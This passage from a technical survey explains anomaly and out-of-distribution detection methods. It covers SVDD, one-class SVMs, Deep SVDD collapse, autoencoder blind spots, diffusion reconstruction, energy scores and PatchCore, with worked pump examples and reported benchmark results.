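The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which an example's squared distance from the centre exceeds R², or zero if the example is inside the ball. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily slack is penalised. The detector labels x an anomaly if ‖x − c‖² > R². Ruff and colleagues show that the R² term also follows from assuming that anomalies are uniformly distributed, because the term is an upper limit on the expected loss from anomalies that fall inside the ball.

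A ball around raw readings is a crude boundary. The smallest ball that holds the two-speed pump's five healthy readings (1.6, 2.0, 2.4, 5.8 and 6.2) is the interval from 1.6 to 6.2. Its centre is 3.9, so judged by distance from the centre, a reading of 4.0 looks more normal than any of the five, even though it falls in the wide gap between 2.4 and 5.8.

A kernel solves this problem. It is a function k(x, y) that measures similarity and equals the dot product of φ(x) and φ(y), where φ maps inputs into a space with many more dimensions. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

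k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2h²),

which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for inputs many widths h apart. In the new space, the squared distance between two inputs is 2 − 2k(x, y). The ball's centre is a weighted average of the training examples, c = Σ αᵢ φ(xᵢ), so the detector can compute every distance it needs from kernel values alone. A ball in that space can correspond to a region of almost any shape among the original readings, including one in several pieces.

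### Separating the data from the origin

Schölkopf and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, use a flat boundary instead. Their one-class support vector machine looks for the plane in kernel space that separates the examples from the origin by the widest margin. It minimises

½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here w is the direction perpendicular to the plane, and the plane lies at a distance ρ/‖w‖ from the origin. The decision function is

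f(x) = sign(Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ),

where +1 means normal and −1 means anomalous.

Separating the data from the origin makes sense with a Gaussian kernel because the origin stands for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. An input far from every training example has a kernel value near 0 with all of them, so the sum in f(x) is near 0, as it would be at the origin.

With other kernels, the origin can represent anomalies poorly. If k(x, y) = xy, the one-speed pump's detector with ν = 0.05 accepts every vibration above about 1.2, so it rejects a stalled pump at 0 but accepts a worn bearing at 8. Khan and Madden call this the "problem of origin", because the method treats the origin as the place where anomalies lie.

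The ball and the plane give the same detector whenever k(x, x) is the same for all inputs, as it is for the Gaussian kernel. Every φ(x) then has the same length, so the mapped inputs all lie on a sphere, and the ball and the plane each cut a cap from its surface. The two methods also find the same weights, because both problems reduce to minimising Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over weights that add up to 1 and lie between 0 and 1/νn. With a polynomial kernel, k(x, x) varies and the two methods can disagree.

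### What ν controls

With 1,000 training examples and ν = 0.05, νn is 50, so each unit of slack adds 1/50 to the objective. If m examples lie outside the ball, shrinking R² by a small amount δ lowers the objective by δ but adds mδ/50 in slack. Shrinking the ball therefore improves the objective when m is below 50, and if m is above 50, the ball should grow. As a result, at most 50 examples, or 5%, end up outside.

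The support vectors are the examples on or outside the boundary. Only they can have weights above zero. No weight can exceed 1/50 and the weights add up to 1, so there must be at least 50 support vectors. For instance, 47 examples might lie outside the boundary and 6 exactly on it. The 47 each have the maximum weight of 0.02, for a total of 0.94, and the other 6 share the remaining 0.06. The detector can discard the other 947 examples because they do not affect its decisions.

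ν is an upper bound on the share of training examples outside the boundary and a lower bound on the share that are support vectors. At ν = 1, every weight must be 1/n, and the sum in f(x) becomes the kernel density estimate, apart from a constant factor. As ν decreases, more of the interior examples have zero weight.

The upper bound applies only to training data. The fraction of new healthy readings that trigger alarms can be far higher than ν, so the engineer should measure the false alarm rate on readings that the detector has not trained on. ν also does not determine which examples fall outside the boundary. If 30 of the 1,000 readings come from worn bearings, ν = 0.05 allows the detector to exclude them all, but it may still accept a separate region around a tight cluster of them. With ν = 0.01, at least 20 of the 30 must lie inside the boundary.

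### Choosing the kernel width

The kernel width h affects the boundary as much as ν does. The table shows its effect for the five pump readings, with ν low enough that none may fall outside the boundary. The last column assumes a sensor range of 0 to 10.

| Width h | Accepted readings | Support vectors | Share of sensor range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | practically only the five training readings | 5 | about 0% |
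| 0.5 | 1.6–2.4 and 5.8–6.2 | 4 | 12% |
| 2 | 1.6–2.8 and 5.0–6.2 | 2 | 24% |
| 4 | 1.6–6.2 | 2 | 46% |

At the narrowest width, the boundary encloses each training reading separately, and the detector rejects almost everything new. At the widest, these separate regions have merged into one loose region that includes the faulty reading of 4.0.

Suppose the engineer checks these detectors against two more healthy readings, 2.2 and 6.0. The narrowest kernel rejects both, so the engineer can rule it out. The other three accept both, and the healthy readings do not show that the widest one would miss a fault at 4.0. Held-out normal readings can show that the bandwidth in kernel density estimation is too large, but not that a boundary is too loose.

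Tax and Duin's 2001 solution was to scatter artificial anomalies evenly in and around the normal data and use the fraction the detector accepts to estimate the volume of the accepted region. Among the widths that accept enough healthy readings, the engineer can choose the one with the smallest volume, which here is 0.5. This method again assumes that anomalies are uniformly distributed.

Testing a boundary with artificial anomalies also becomes difficult when the data has many features. A ball that just fits inside a cube fills 79% of it in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten, so artificial anomalies drawn from a cube almost never land near the data, and even a loose boundary appears to reject them all. Tax and Duin drew them from a ball instead, and Khan and Madden report that this is feasible for up to about 30 features.

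There may also be no single width that suits the whole dataset. Khan and Madden note that when density varies a lot, SVDD starts to reject normal examples from sparse groups. The local outlier factor addresses the same problem for distance-based detectors.

### Deep SVDD

Kernel methods also need suitable features and a lot of memory. *Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification* (2026) lists both among the limitations that motivated deep versions. A training set of 100,000 examples has 10 billion pairwise kernel values, and with ν = 0.05 the finished detector must store at least 5,000 of the examples.

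Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replaced the kernel's fixed mapping with a neural network φ(x; W) that learns its weights W from the normal data. Their method, Deep SVDD, trains the network to place every normal example close to a fixed centre c by minimising

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖²,

where Wˡ contains the weights of layer l. The second term, called weight decay, discourages large weights. The novelty score is the squared distance ‖φ(x; W) − c‖², and the detector needs to store only the network and the centre. A second version keeps the radius, the slack and ν from the kernel method. It alternates between training the network for a few passes over the data and recalculating R.

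The idea is that a network can bring all the normal examples together only by picking out what they have in common, so an input that lacks those features should land further from them. However, the objective does not require that separation, because training involves no anomalies.

### How the network collapses

The first term of the objective cannot be negative, and it equals zero if φ(x; W) = c for every x. A network can therefore fit the normal data perfectly by ignoring its input and always outputting c. It then gives every anomaly a score of zero too, so its AUROC is 0.5. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and identify three design choices that permit it. A single-neuron network that reads the vibration x of the one-speed pump can show how each choice permits collapse.

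For the network φ(x) = wx, the centre c must be fixed at a nonzero value, such as 1. Setting w to 0 makes every output 0, so the loss vanishes if c is fixed at 0 or if training can move it there. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues set c to the network's average output before this training begins.

A bias term, a constant that the neuron adds to its output, allows collapse even with a fixed centre. For φ(x) = wx + b, the solution w = 0 and b = 1 maps every reading to 1. Weight decay does not help, because it pushes w towards 0.

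Even without a bias, a network with a bounded activation function can map both normal and abnormal inputs almost exactly to the centre. A neuron applies its activation function, which is nonlinear, to its weighted sum. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), never exceeds 1. If φ(x) = σ(20x), any vibration above 0.5 produces an output of at least 0.9999, so healthy pumps and worn bearings both land almost exactly on the centre. An unbounded function avoids this, as does one whose only bound is 0, such as ReLU, which outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

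With all three routes closed, the network is φ(x) = wx with c = 1. Ignoring weight decay, the best weight for healthy readings with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 is 2/4.25, or 0.47. The detector then scores both faults far above a healthy reading: a reading of 2 scores 0.003, a stalled pump scores 1 and a worn bearing at 8 scores 7.6.

These rules do not always prevent collapse. Suppose the pump has a second sensor that measures supply voltage and always reads 230. A weight of 1/230 on voltage and 0 on vibration maps every reading to 1, so the constant feature acts as a bias. The version with ν does not prevent collapse either, because a collapsed network leaves no training examples outside the ball.

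### The original results

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues tested Deep SVDD on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs. They took each of the ten classes in turn as the normal class and used the other nine as anomalies. Deep SVDD had an average AUROC of 0.948 on the digits, compared with 0.913 for kernel SVDD. Both methods averaged 0.648 on the photographs.

The photographs were much harder for both methods, and kernel SVDD did better on some classes. With frogs as the normal class, its AUROC was 0.747, against 0.677 for Deep SVDD. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues noticed that frog pictures tend to share overall colours and that truck pictures tend to have a horizontal split between street and sky. A network that builds its features from small patches may be poorly suited to such patterns. They also chose the kernel's width using a tenth of the test images,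 with labels, which gave kernel SVDD an unusual advantage and slightly inflated its results. Their use of labels also shows how hard it is to choose the width without anomalies.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since later detectors score far higher on the same photographs. One weakness of Deep SVDD may be that it started from the weights of an autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its input. Hayashi and colleagues argue that features specialised for rebuilding an image are not much help in telling classes apart.

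### Other remedies for collapse

Banning biases and bounded activations limits what a network can learn, so later methods changed the objective instead. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes two additions that make biases and bounded activations safe to use again. One penalises the network when its outputs vary too little within a small batch of examples, and the other injects noise through an extra classification loss. Other methods require the network to keep enough information to rebuild its input, or train it to separate normal examples from artificial anomalies. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) explains that training with artificial anomalies works for one such method, DROCC, because a network that maps everything to one point cannot tell them from normal examples.

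Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, found a remedy in density estimation. They use a normalising flow that stretches space by the same factor everywhere. If the transformed data should follow a Gaussian with centre c and variance ½ in each direction, then

−log p(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖² − log |det J| + constant,

where |det J| is the stretching factor. The first term is Deep SVDD's score. The second depends only on the network's weights, so it takes the place of weight decay. As the network approaches collapse, the stretching factor approaches 0 and −log |det J| grows without limit.

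For the pump, let c = 1 and φ(x) = ax + b, so the stretching factor is |a|. Training now gives a = √2 and b = −1.83, even though the network has a bias. The score is 2(x − 2)², which puts the readings in the same order as a Gaussian density.

The result connects the two families of methods, but the detector also has the weaknesses of density-based detectors. An anomaly that maps close to the centre still looks normal, as the house numbers did. Flows that stretch space evenly can also represent fewer distributions, a limitation that *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* raises about an earlier method of this kind. Abu Zaid and colleagues still report consistent gains on two sets of industrial images when they put such flows into three existing defect detectors. Those detectors had used ordinary flows, so the gains do not measure an improvement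 over Deep SVDD.

### Deep boundaries in 2025 and 2026

Deep SVDD is still in use. *One-Class Intrusion Detection with Dynamic Graphs* (2025) applies it to computer networks, and *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* (2026) applies both kernel SVDD and Deep SVDD to radar signals. The radar detectors use a second set of training data to set the threshold for the false alarm rate the user chooses, rather than relying on the training objective to set that rate.

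*Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists collapse as a risk of Deep SVDD, but also criticises the method for estimating the centre and radius by rules of thumb instead of optimising them with the network. In the paper's illustration, the resulting sphere clearly deviates from the true one. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) found that minimising the average distance to the centre does not spread the normal data evenly inside the sphere, and a large part of it can remain empty. An anomaly that lands in the empty part gets the same score as a normal input at the same distance from the centre.

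One way to avoid these problems is to separate feature learning from boundary fitting again. If an engineer freezes a network trained for another purpose and fits only the boundary, the fitting step cannot collapse the features. Kernel methods can then fit a more flexible boundary than a single sphere. *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin ℓp-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) combines deep features with kernel SVDD in this way, though its objective also uses example anomalies to widen the margin.

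## Detectors that reconstruct the input

Reconstruction detectors compress an input into a few numbers, rebuild it from those numbers and use the error as the novelty score. If e is the encoder that compresses the input, g the decoder that rebuilds it and D the number of features, the score is usually the mean squared error:

z(x) = (1/D) ‖x − g(e(x))‖².

Training reduces this error on normal data. The detector then relies on the model rebuilding anomalies badly. As with Deep SVDD, nothing in the training objective enforces this. Without compression or some other restriction, the model could copy every input, and every score would be zero.

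Ruff and colleagues describe two assumptions about normal data that make compression possible. The first is that the data lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions than there are features. For example, a photograph of a cup has thousands of pixels, but a few numbers for the cup's position, angle and colour explain most of the differences between photographs. The second is that a limited number of typical examples represent the data well. The k-means detector uses this second assumption and reconstructs each input as the nearest centre.

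### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the d directions in which the normal data vary most and keeps only an input's position along them. No other linear compression to d numbers has a lower squared error on the training data.

In the earlier example, motor current and water flow are measured in standard deviations from their means, and the first direction is the diagonal along which both rise together. If PCA keeps only that direction, it rebuilds an input with both values at +2 exactly, so the score is 0. It rebuilds an input with current at +2 and flow at −2 as (0, 0), so the score is 4. The Mahalanobis distance also separates these two inputs, but it increases with distance along the diagonal too. If both values rise to +20, the Mahalanobis distance is 20.5, while the PCA score is still 0.

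A simpler case shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose every normal input has the form (a, a), with a between 0 and 1. One number describes such an input, and PCA with one component rebuilds any (x₁, x₂) as (m, m), where m = (x₁ + x₂)/2.

- For (100, 100), m is 100 and the error is 0, although the nearest normal input, (1, 1), is 140 away.
- For (0.5, 0.7), m is 0.6 and the mean squared error is (0.1² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.01, although the normal input (0.6, 0.6) is only 0.14 away.

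No threshold can flag the first input without also flagging every normal one.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that PCA always has this flaw, building on work by Bourlard and Kamp from 1988. Let V be the matrix whose d columns are the directions that PCA keeps. The columns are perpendicular and have length 1, so VᵀV = I. After subtracting the mean, PCA rebuilds a row of features x as xVVᵀ. Now take any list of d numbers c and let a = cVᵀ. Then

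aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

so the error is zero. Since c can be as long as one likes, a can be as far away as one likes. To move away from all the training examples at once, one starts at the edge of the data and goes outwards.

The same proof applies to linear autoencoders, which have no activation functions. Their layers, however many there are, multiply out to one encoding matrix and one decoding matrix. The best solution keeps the same directions as PCA, so the detector has the same blind spots.

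### Nonlinear autoencoders

Activation functions do not necessarily remove the flaw. For the inputs (a, a), an autoencoder with a single ReLU neuron can compute h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and output (h/2, h/2). It rebuilds (−1, −1) as (0, 0), with an error of 1, but rebuilds (100, 100) exactly. Bouman and Heskes suggest that larger ReLU networks behave similarly. Beyond the edge of the data, the same neurons may stay active no matter how far the input moves, so the network behaves like a linear network.

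In tests on small two-dimensional datasets, autoencoders compressed each point to one number and were trained to rebuild it. After training on a single round cluster, a ReLU network rebuilt points well outside the cluster almost perfectly, with lower error than in much of the cluster itself. The same happened beyond the ends of a noisy parabola, even with a larger network. When the normal data formed two clusters, the network also rebuilt points in the empty space between them.

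Sigmoid neurons have bounded outputs, so they cannot reconstruct an input far from the data. This makes Deep SVDD prone to collapse but helps detectors that reconstruct the input. The sigmoid network fitted a single cluster well and did not extrapolate beyond it, but with two clusters it reconstructed a strip of points between them better than many normal points. Networks made entirely of sigmoid neurons are also hard to train when they have many layers.

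Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, with each image compressed to two numbers. They decoded a grid of points in this two-dimensional space and measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt the resulting images. One image resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal digit was 8.47. Another autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, rebuilt a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for real 0s and 1s.

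Bouman and Heskes searched for these pictures, so their results show that blind spots exist but not how often a real anomaly would land in one. Some generalisation is welcome. For example, they found a region of low error at the edge of the 1s that contained a slanted 1, which was unusual but still normal. The blind spots varied with the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some disappeared after one pass over the training data and returned after the next. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for blind spots before using a detector, with gradient descent if the compressed space is too large for a grid, though finding none does not guarantee that there are none.

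Another precaution is to train several networks. *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026) trains ten and flags objects whose reconstruction errors are large in several of them. This avoids alarms caused by one network's peculiarities, but it still misses anomalies that all ten reconstruct well.

### Rebuilding too much or too little

In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) describe how a model misses anomalies if it can reconstruct too much, and gives high anomaly scores to valid normal inputs if it can reconstruct too little.

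Suppose a pump has three sensors and spends half its time in mode A and half in mode B. The first sensor's reading varies in both modes, the second's only in mode A and the third's only in mode B. The readings that vary are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the others stay at 0.

A linear autoencoder that rebuilds both modes perfectly must rebuild (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). Because it is linear, it must also rebuild their sum, (0, 2, 2), which the healthy pump never produces. Yamaç and colleagues call this join blindness, after the join, the smallest linear space that contains all the normal groups.

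If the autoencoder can keep only one number, it keeps the first reading, which both modes share, because the second and third readings each have a variance of only ½ over all the data. It then rebuilds the healthy input (0, 2, 0) as (0, 0, 0), with an error of 1.33. This is called meet preference, because the meet is the part that all the groups have in common.

The ideal model would keep the first reading and either the second or the third, but not both. It would rebuild (0, 2, 0) exactly and (0, 2, 2) with an error of 1.33, which no linear model can do. In a small experiment by Yamaç and colleagues, the normal data lay on two lines and the anomalies on the plane that contains both. A linear autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.456 when it kept two numbers and 0.422 when it kept one. A ReLU autoencoder that kept two numbers reached 1.000.

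Both failures also appeared in a test on sharp and blurred photographs. Yamaç and colleagues measured each model's reconstruction accuracy in decibels, where higher is better. A plain autoencoder trained on sharp photographs scored 63.0 on sharp pictures and 62.7 on strongly blurred ones, so its error hardly distinguished them. A much larger pretrained variational autoencoder scored 27.6 on sharp pictures and 37.0 on blurred ones, because it lost fine detail that the blurred pictures mostly lacked already. Its AUROC was 0.035, a reversal similar to that seen in density models, which give simple images high likelihoods.

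### Push and pull

The remedy that Yamaç and colleagues propose trains the autoencoder on altered copies of normal inputs. If s is a normal input, s̃ its altered copy and ŝ the output when the autoencoder receives s̃, the extra loss is

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α·d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃)),

where d is a distance. The first term pulls the output towards the clean input, and the second pushes it away from the altered one. Suppose s = 2, s̃ = 3 and α = 1. An output of 2.8 nearly copies the altered input and costs 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, while an output of 2 costs nothing. With α = 0 only the pull remains, which makes the network a denoising autoencoder.

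They then freeze this autoencoder and train a second one inside its compressed space, again with push and pull. The second is meant to remove combinations that the first learned to rebuild but that no normal input contains.

The test again used 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits and real pictures of the other seven as anomalies. Bouman and Heskes' two-number autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.866. Keeping nine numbers raised it to 0.893, which suggests that two were too few. Denoising gave 0.895 and push-and-pull gave 0.897, so the push did little in a single stage. A second stage raised the push-and-pull result to 0.909 but left the other two unchanged, because without the push the second stage can copy its input. Hiding parts of the training images and penalising dense codes raised the best result to 0.929.

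A separate analysis by digit shows where the second stage helps. In this analysis, the detector raises an alarm if either the final image error or the second stage's change to the compressed representation is unusually large. Together, the two tests have a false alarm rate of about 5%.

| Anomalous digit | Caught by image error | Caught only by second-stage change | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 88% | 1% | 12% |
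| 6 | 58% | 6% | 36% |
| 1 | 12% | 48% | 40% |
| 9 | 10% | 3% | 87% |

The image error misses the digit 1 because the first stage can reconstruct it from what it has learned about 4, 5 and 7. The second stage often turns the 1 into something like a 7, which reveals it as an anomaly. Most 9s still go undetected by both tests. Yamaç and colleagues attribute this to the use of pixel distance, since a 9 can be very close to a normal digit by that measure.

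The gains on other datasets vary. On CIFAR-10, with one class at a time treated as normal, the average AUROC rose from 0.690 for the plain autoencoder to 0.717 for the two-stage version. On CIFAR-100, the two-stage version reached 0.689, well below the 0.787 of a method that learns to recognise geometric transformations of images. In these benchmark tests, Yamaç and colleagues used a validation set containing anomalies, which a one-class user would not have, to choose which version of each network to keep.

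The two-stage version had an AUROC of 0.9996 on the strongly blurred photographs, but its altered training copies included simpler kinds of blur. It also detected rain and underwater pictures, which were absent from training, with average AUROCs of 0.958 and 0.985. The sharp pictures in those tests came from a different collection, so the detector may partly have picked up differences in content or resolution. The theoretical guarantee covers only the alterations used in training, and the user must choose the number of stages by hand.

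### Memories, latent densities and bottlenecks

Earlier fixes restrict what the decoder can receive. *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (2019) introduced MemAE, an autoencoder with a memory of typical normal codes. MemAE uses the encoder's output only to look up the most similar stored codes, and the decoder reconstructs the input from a combination of them. The reconstruction of an anomaly should therefore look like a normal input.

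Combining stored codes can let the detector rebuild anomalies. If the memory for the two-speed pump contains 2 and 6, an equal mixture rebuilds the faulty reading of 4 exactly, so the detector must limit how many codes it combines. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Memory Augmented Generative Adversarial Networks for Anomaly Detection*, instead train their model so that most normal codes fall within the region spanned by the memory and anomalies fall outside it. The pump reading of 4 would still lie inside that region unless the encoder moved it. Bouman and Heskes also object that a memory severely reduces the ability to rebuild normal data and complicates training.

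A second repair checks whether the compressed code is unusual, either by fitting a Gaussian mixture to the codes of normal data or by measuring the code's Mahalanobis distance from those of normal data. This catches (100, 100), whose code is far outside the normal range. It cannot replace the reconstruction error, because (0.5, 0.7) has the same code as the normal input (0.6, 0.6). Bouman and Heskes add that anomalies can have codes close to normal ones in practice. In the CIFAR-10 comparison that Yamaç and colleagues report, MemAE averaged 0.585 and DAGMM, which uses a Gaussian mixture, averaged 0.544. Both are below the plain autoencoder's 0.690, though the networks may have differed in design.

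*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) trains the autoencoder so that its error rises as the density of the training data falls. This addresses the blind spots directly, but the error then has the same weaknesses as density when used as an anomaly score.

The simplest repair is a smaller bottleneck, the layer that holds the compressed code. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, prove that an autoencoder cannot learn to copy every input if its bottleneck is less than half as wide as the layers on either side. They argue that the code should carry as much information as the normal data contain and no more. Their AUROCs for different code sizes on two sets of chest X-rays and two of brain scans show both of the failures that Yamaç and colleagues describe:

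| Numbers in the code | RSNA (chest) | VinDr-CXR (chest) | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 (brain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

With the best code size for each dataset, the plain autoencoder had a higher AUROC than MemAE on all four. But the best size ranged from 4 to 32, and it cannot be determined from normal data alone. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of medical anomaly detectors, found code size to be the most effective control but noted that researchers still choose it using test results.

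Even a small bottleneck can leave blind spots. If normal inputs have the form (a, a, a), a one-number code satisfies Cai and colleagues' condition, yet the detector rebuilds (100, 100, 100) exactly. The image blind spots that Bouman and Heskes found occurred with a code of only two numbers.

Training on altered inputs predates push and pull. Denoising autoencoders do this, and other autoencoders train on synthetic anomalies or on inputs with small changes chosen to mislead the network. Bouman and Heskes accept that some of these do better on benchmarks, but point out that nobody has measured how much of the gain comes from removing blind spots. The effect of the alterations depends on the data. When Yamaç and colleagues used one digit at a time as the normal class, the pull alone raised the average AUROC from 0.947 to 0.985, and the push added less than 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the pull added 0.004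 and the push a further 0.02.

### Masked and diffusion reconstruction

A masked model hides part of the input and predicts it from the rest, so it cannot copy the hidden part. If current is +2 and flow is −2, a model that predicts flow from current might give +1.8, an error of 3.8. However, a masked model can still extrapolate. If normal inputs have the form (a, a), a linear model given only the first value of (100, 100) predicts the second correctly. *Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for false alarms and missed anomalies, but under the assumption that the reconstruction model is well specified.

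Diffusion detectors corrupt the whole image. *Group Equivariant Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Computational Cytology* (2026) describes a detector that adds noise to a picture of a cell, removes it step by step with a model trained on normal cells, and uses the mean squared difference between the result and the original as the anomaly score. The noise should hide the anomaly, and the model should fill in something normal.

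Zhang (2026), in *SurvAD*, measured how much of an anomaly survives. Let a be the share of the anomaly present in the image at one step and l the share that remains in the model's prediction of the clean image. The share at the next step is

ρa + (1 − ρ)l,

where ρ is the ratio of the new noise level to the old one. If the noise level halves and the model's prediction has removed the anomaly completely, half of the anomaly is still there at the next step.

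When the detector DeCo-Diff reconstructed photographs of industrial products and materials, a median of 34% of a synthetic defect remained after one step and 58% after five. For real defects, the figures were 59% and 79%. Using fewer steps removes more of the defect but also more of the normal detail. Going from five steps to one lowered pixel-level AUPRC by about 0.22 on carpet and leather, where normal texture matters most, and raised it by 0.03 on metal grids. Zhang tried ten changes to the sampling or training, but none raised the average AUPRC from its initial 0.768 to more than 0.787. Adding a separate network, trained on synthetic defects to compare each image with its reconstruction, raised the average to 0.807.

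*OpenMAP-HIE* (2026) detects brain lesions in newborns by adding up differences between the model's predictions at several noise levels. Its results matched the true lesions much better than those from final reconstructions, which can cause false alarms even when they look plausible. Intermediate noise levels were the most useful because they partly hid the lesion but kept enough of the patient's own anatomy for comparison.

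## Detectors built on the features and outputs of trained networks

Most reconstruction detectors compare pixels, which can work well for detecting a scratch or a lesion. This works poorly for semantic anomalies, because two pictures of the same kind of object can differ at almost every pixel. Many detectors therefore use the features or outputs of a network already trained to recognise objects or interpret text.

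### Why pixels and words fall short

Suppose a picture has vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, with black recorded as 0 and white as 1. If the camera moves so that the image shifts sideways by one pixel, every value changes by 1, although a person would see the same stripes. A plain grey picture differs from the original by only 0.5 at each pixel, so it is closer to the original in pixel distance than the shifted stripes are.

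Counting shared words causes a similar problem. Suppose a bank's assistant should answer questions about cards and reject everything else. "My card was declined" shares three of its four words with "My invitation was declined", which the assistant should reject, but only two with "Why won't my card work?", which it should answer.

An image classifier turns pixels into a list of features z, layer by layer. A network that has to separate cats from trucks does best if it responds to things like whiskers and wheels wherever they appear in the image. The output layer computes one number per class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant: ℓₖ = wₖ · z + bₖ. A detector can compute its score from either the logits or z, without retraining the network.

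### Scores from the outputs

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = e^ℓₖ / Σⱼ e^ℓⱼ.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest class probability a network outputs to detect unfamiliar inputs. An input is suspicious if even its most likely class has a low probability, so the novelty score is 1 − max pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of class k. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

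The probabilities themselves are misleading. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. Real digits usually got a higher top probability, so the score still separated them from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. The AUROC was only 0.75 on text, with 15 newsgroup subjects as the normal classes and five others as anomalies.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them:

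E(x) = −log Σₖ e^ℓₖ.

A higher energy means a more anomalous input. Three made-up pictures show how the scores differ for a classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks:

| Picture | Logits (aeroplane, cat, truck) | 1 − max pₖ | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear cat | 1, 10, 1 | 0.0002 | −10.0 |
| An unfamiliar object | −4, 5, −4 | 0.0002 | −5.0 |
| A cat sitting on a truck | 1, 10, 10 | 0.50 | −10.7 |

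The unfamiliar object's logits are each 5 lower than the clear cat's. This multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the softmax, so the first two pictures get the same softmax score but different energies. The picture of the cat on the truck contains two normal objects, but it has the most anomalous softmax score of the three because the classifier splits the probability between their labels. Its energy is the most normal of the three.

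In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number had top softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Across six OOD image sets, switching from the softmax score to energy lowered the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and on images of textures AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

They also argue that energy follows the density of the normal data, but ordinary training does not guarantee this. The usual classification loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding 5 to all the logits for one picture lowers the picture's energy by 5 without changing the loss.

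### Distances between features

The feature list z contains more information than a handful of logits, and the distance-based detectors described earlier can use it directly. A common version of the Mahalanobis detector computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

z(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

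*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scores an input by its distance to the k-th nearest training example. It first divides each feature vector by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) and only the proportions between features count.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) compares the Mahalanobis score with nearest-neighbour detection. The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share the same covariance matrix, which may not hold for a deep network. Nearest-neighbour detection doesn't require this assumption, but the detector has to store the features of its reference examples. For a network with 2,048 features and 1.28 million training images, that is about 2.6 billion numbers, whereas the Mahalanobis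 score needs about 4 million for the class means and covariance matrix.

Their own method is a compromise. It splits each class into clusters and records the smallest and largest value of every feature in each cluster. One version of its score counts how many of a new input's features fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster in the predicted class. These ranges don't capture correlations between features within a cluster, just as separate alarm limits on the pump's sensors don't capture correlations between their readings.

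### PatchCore

A defect may cover only a tiny part of a picture, so factories need features for small regions as well as for the whole image. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021) introduced PatchCore, which compares an image with defect-free examples patch by patch. It works as follows:

1. Pass each defect-free picture through a frozen network that learned to classify ImageNet photographs.
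2. Take features from the middle layers, pooled over small neighbourhoods. The last layers are too specialised in ImageNet's classes and have too coarse a resolution, while features from very early layers are too generic.
3. Store the patch features in a memory bank and discard near-duplicates.
4. Compare every patch of a new picture with the memory. The picture's score is the largest of its patch distances.

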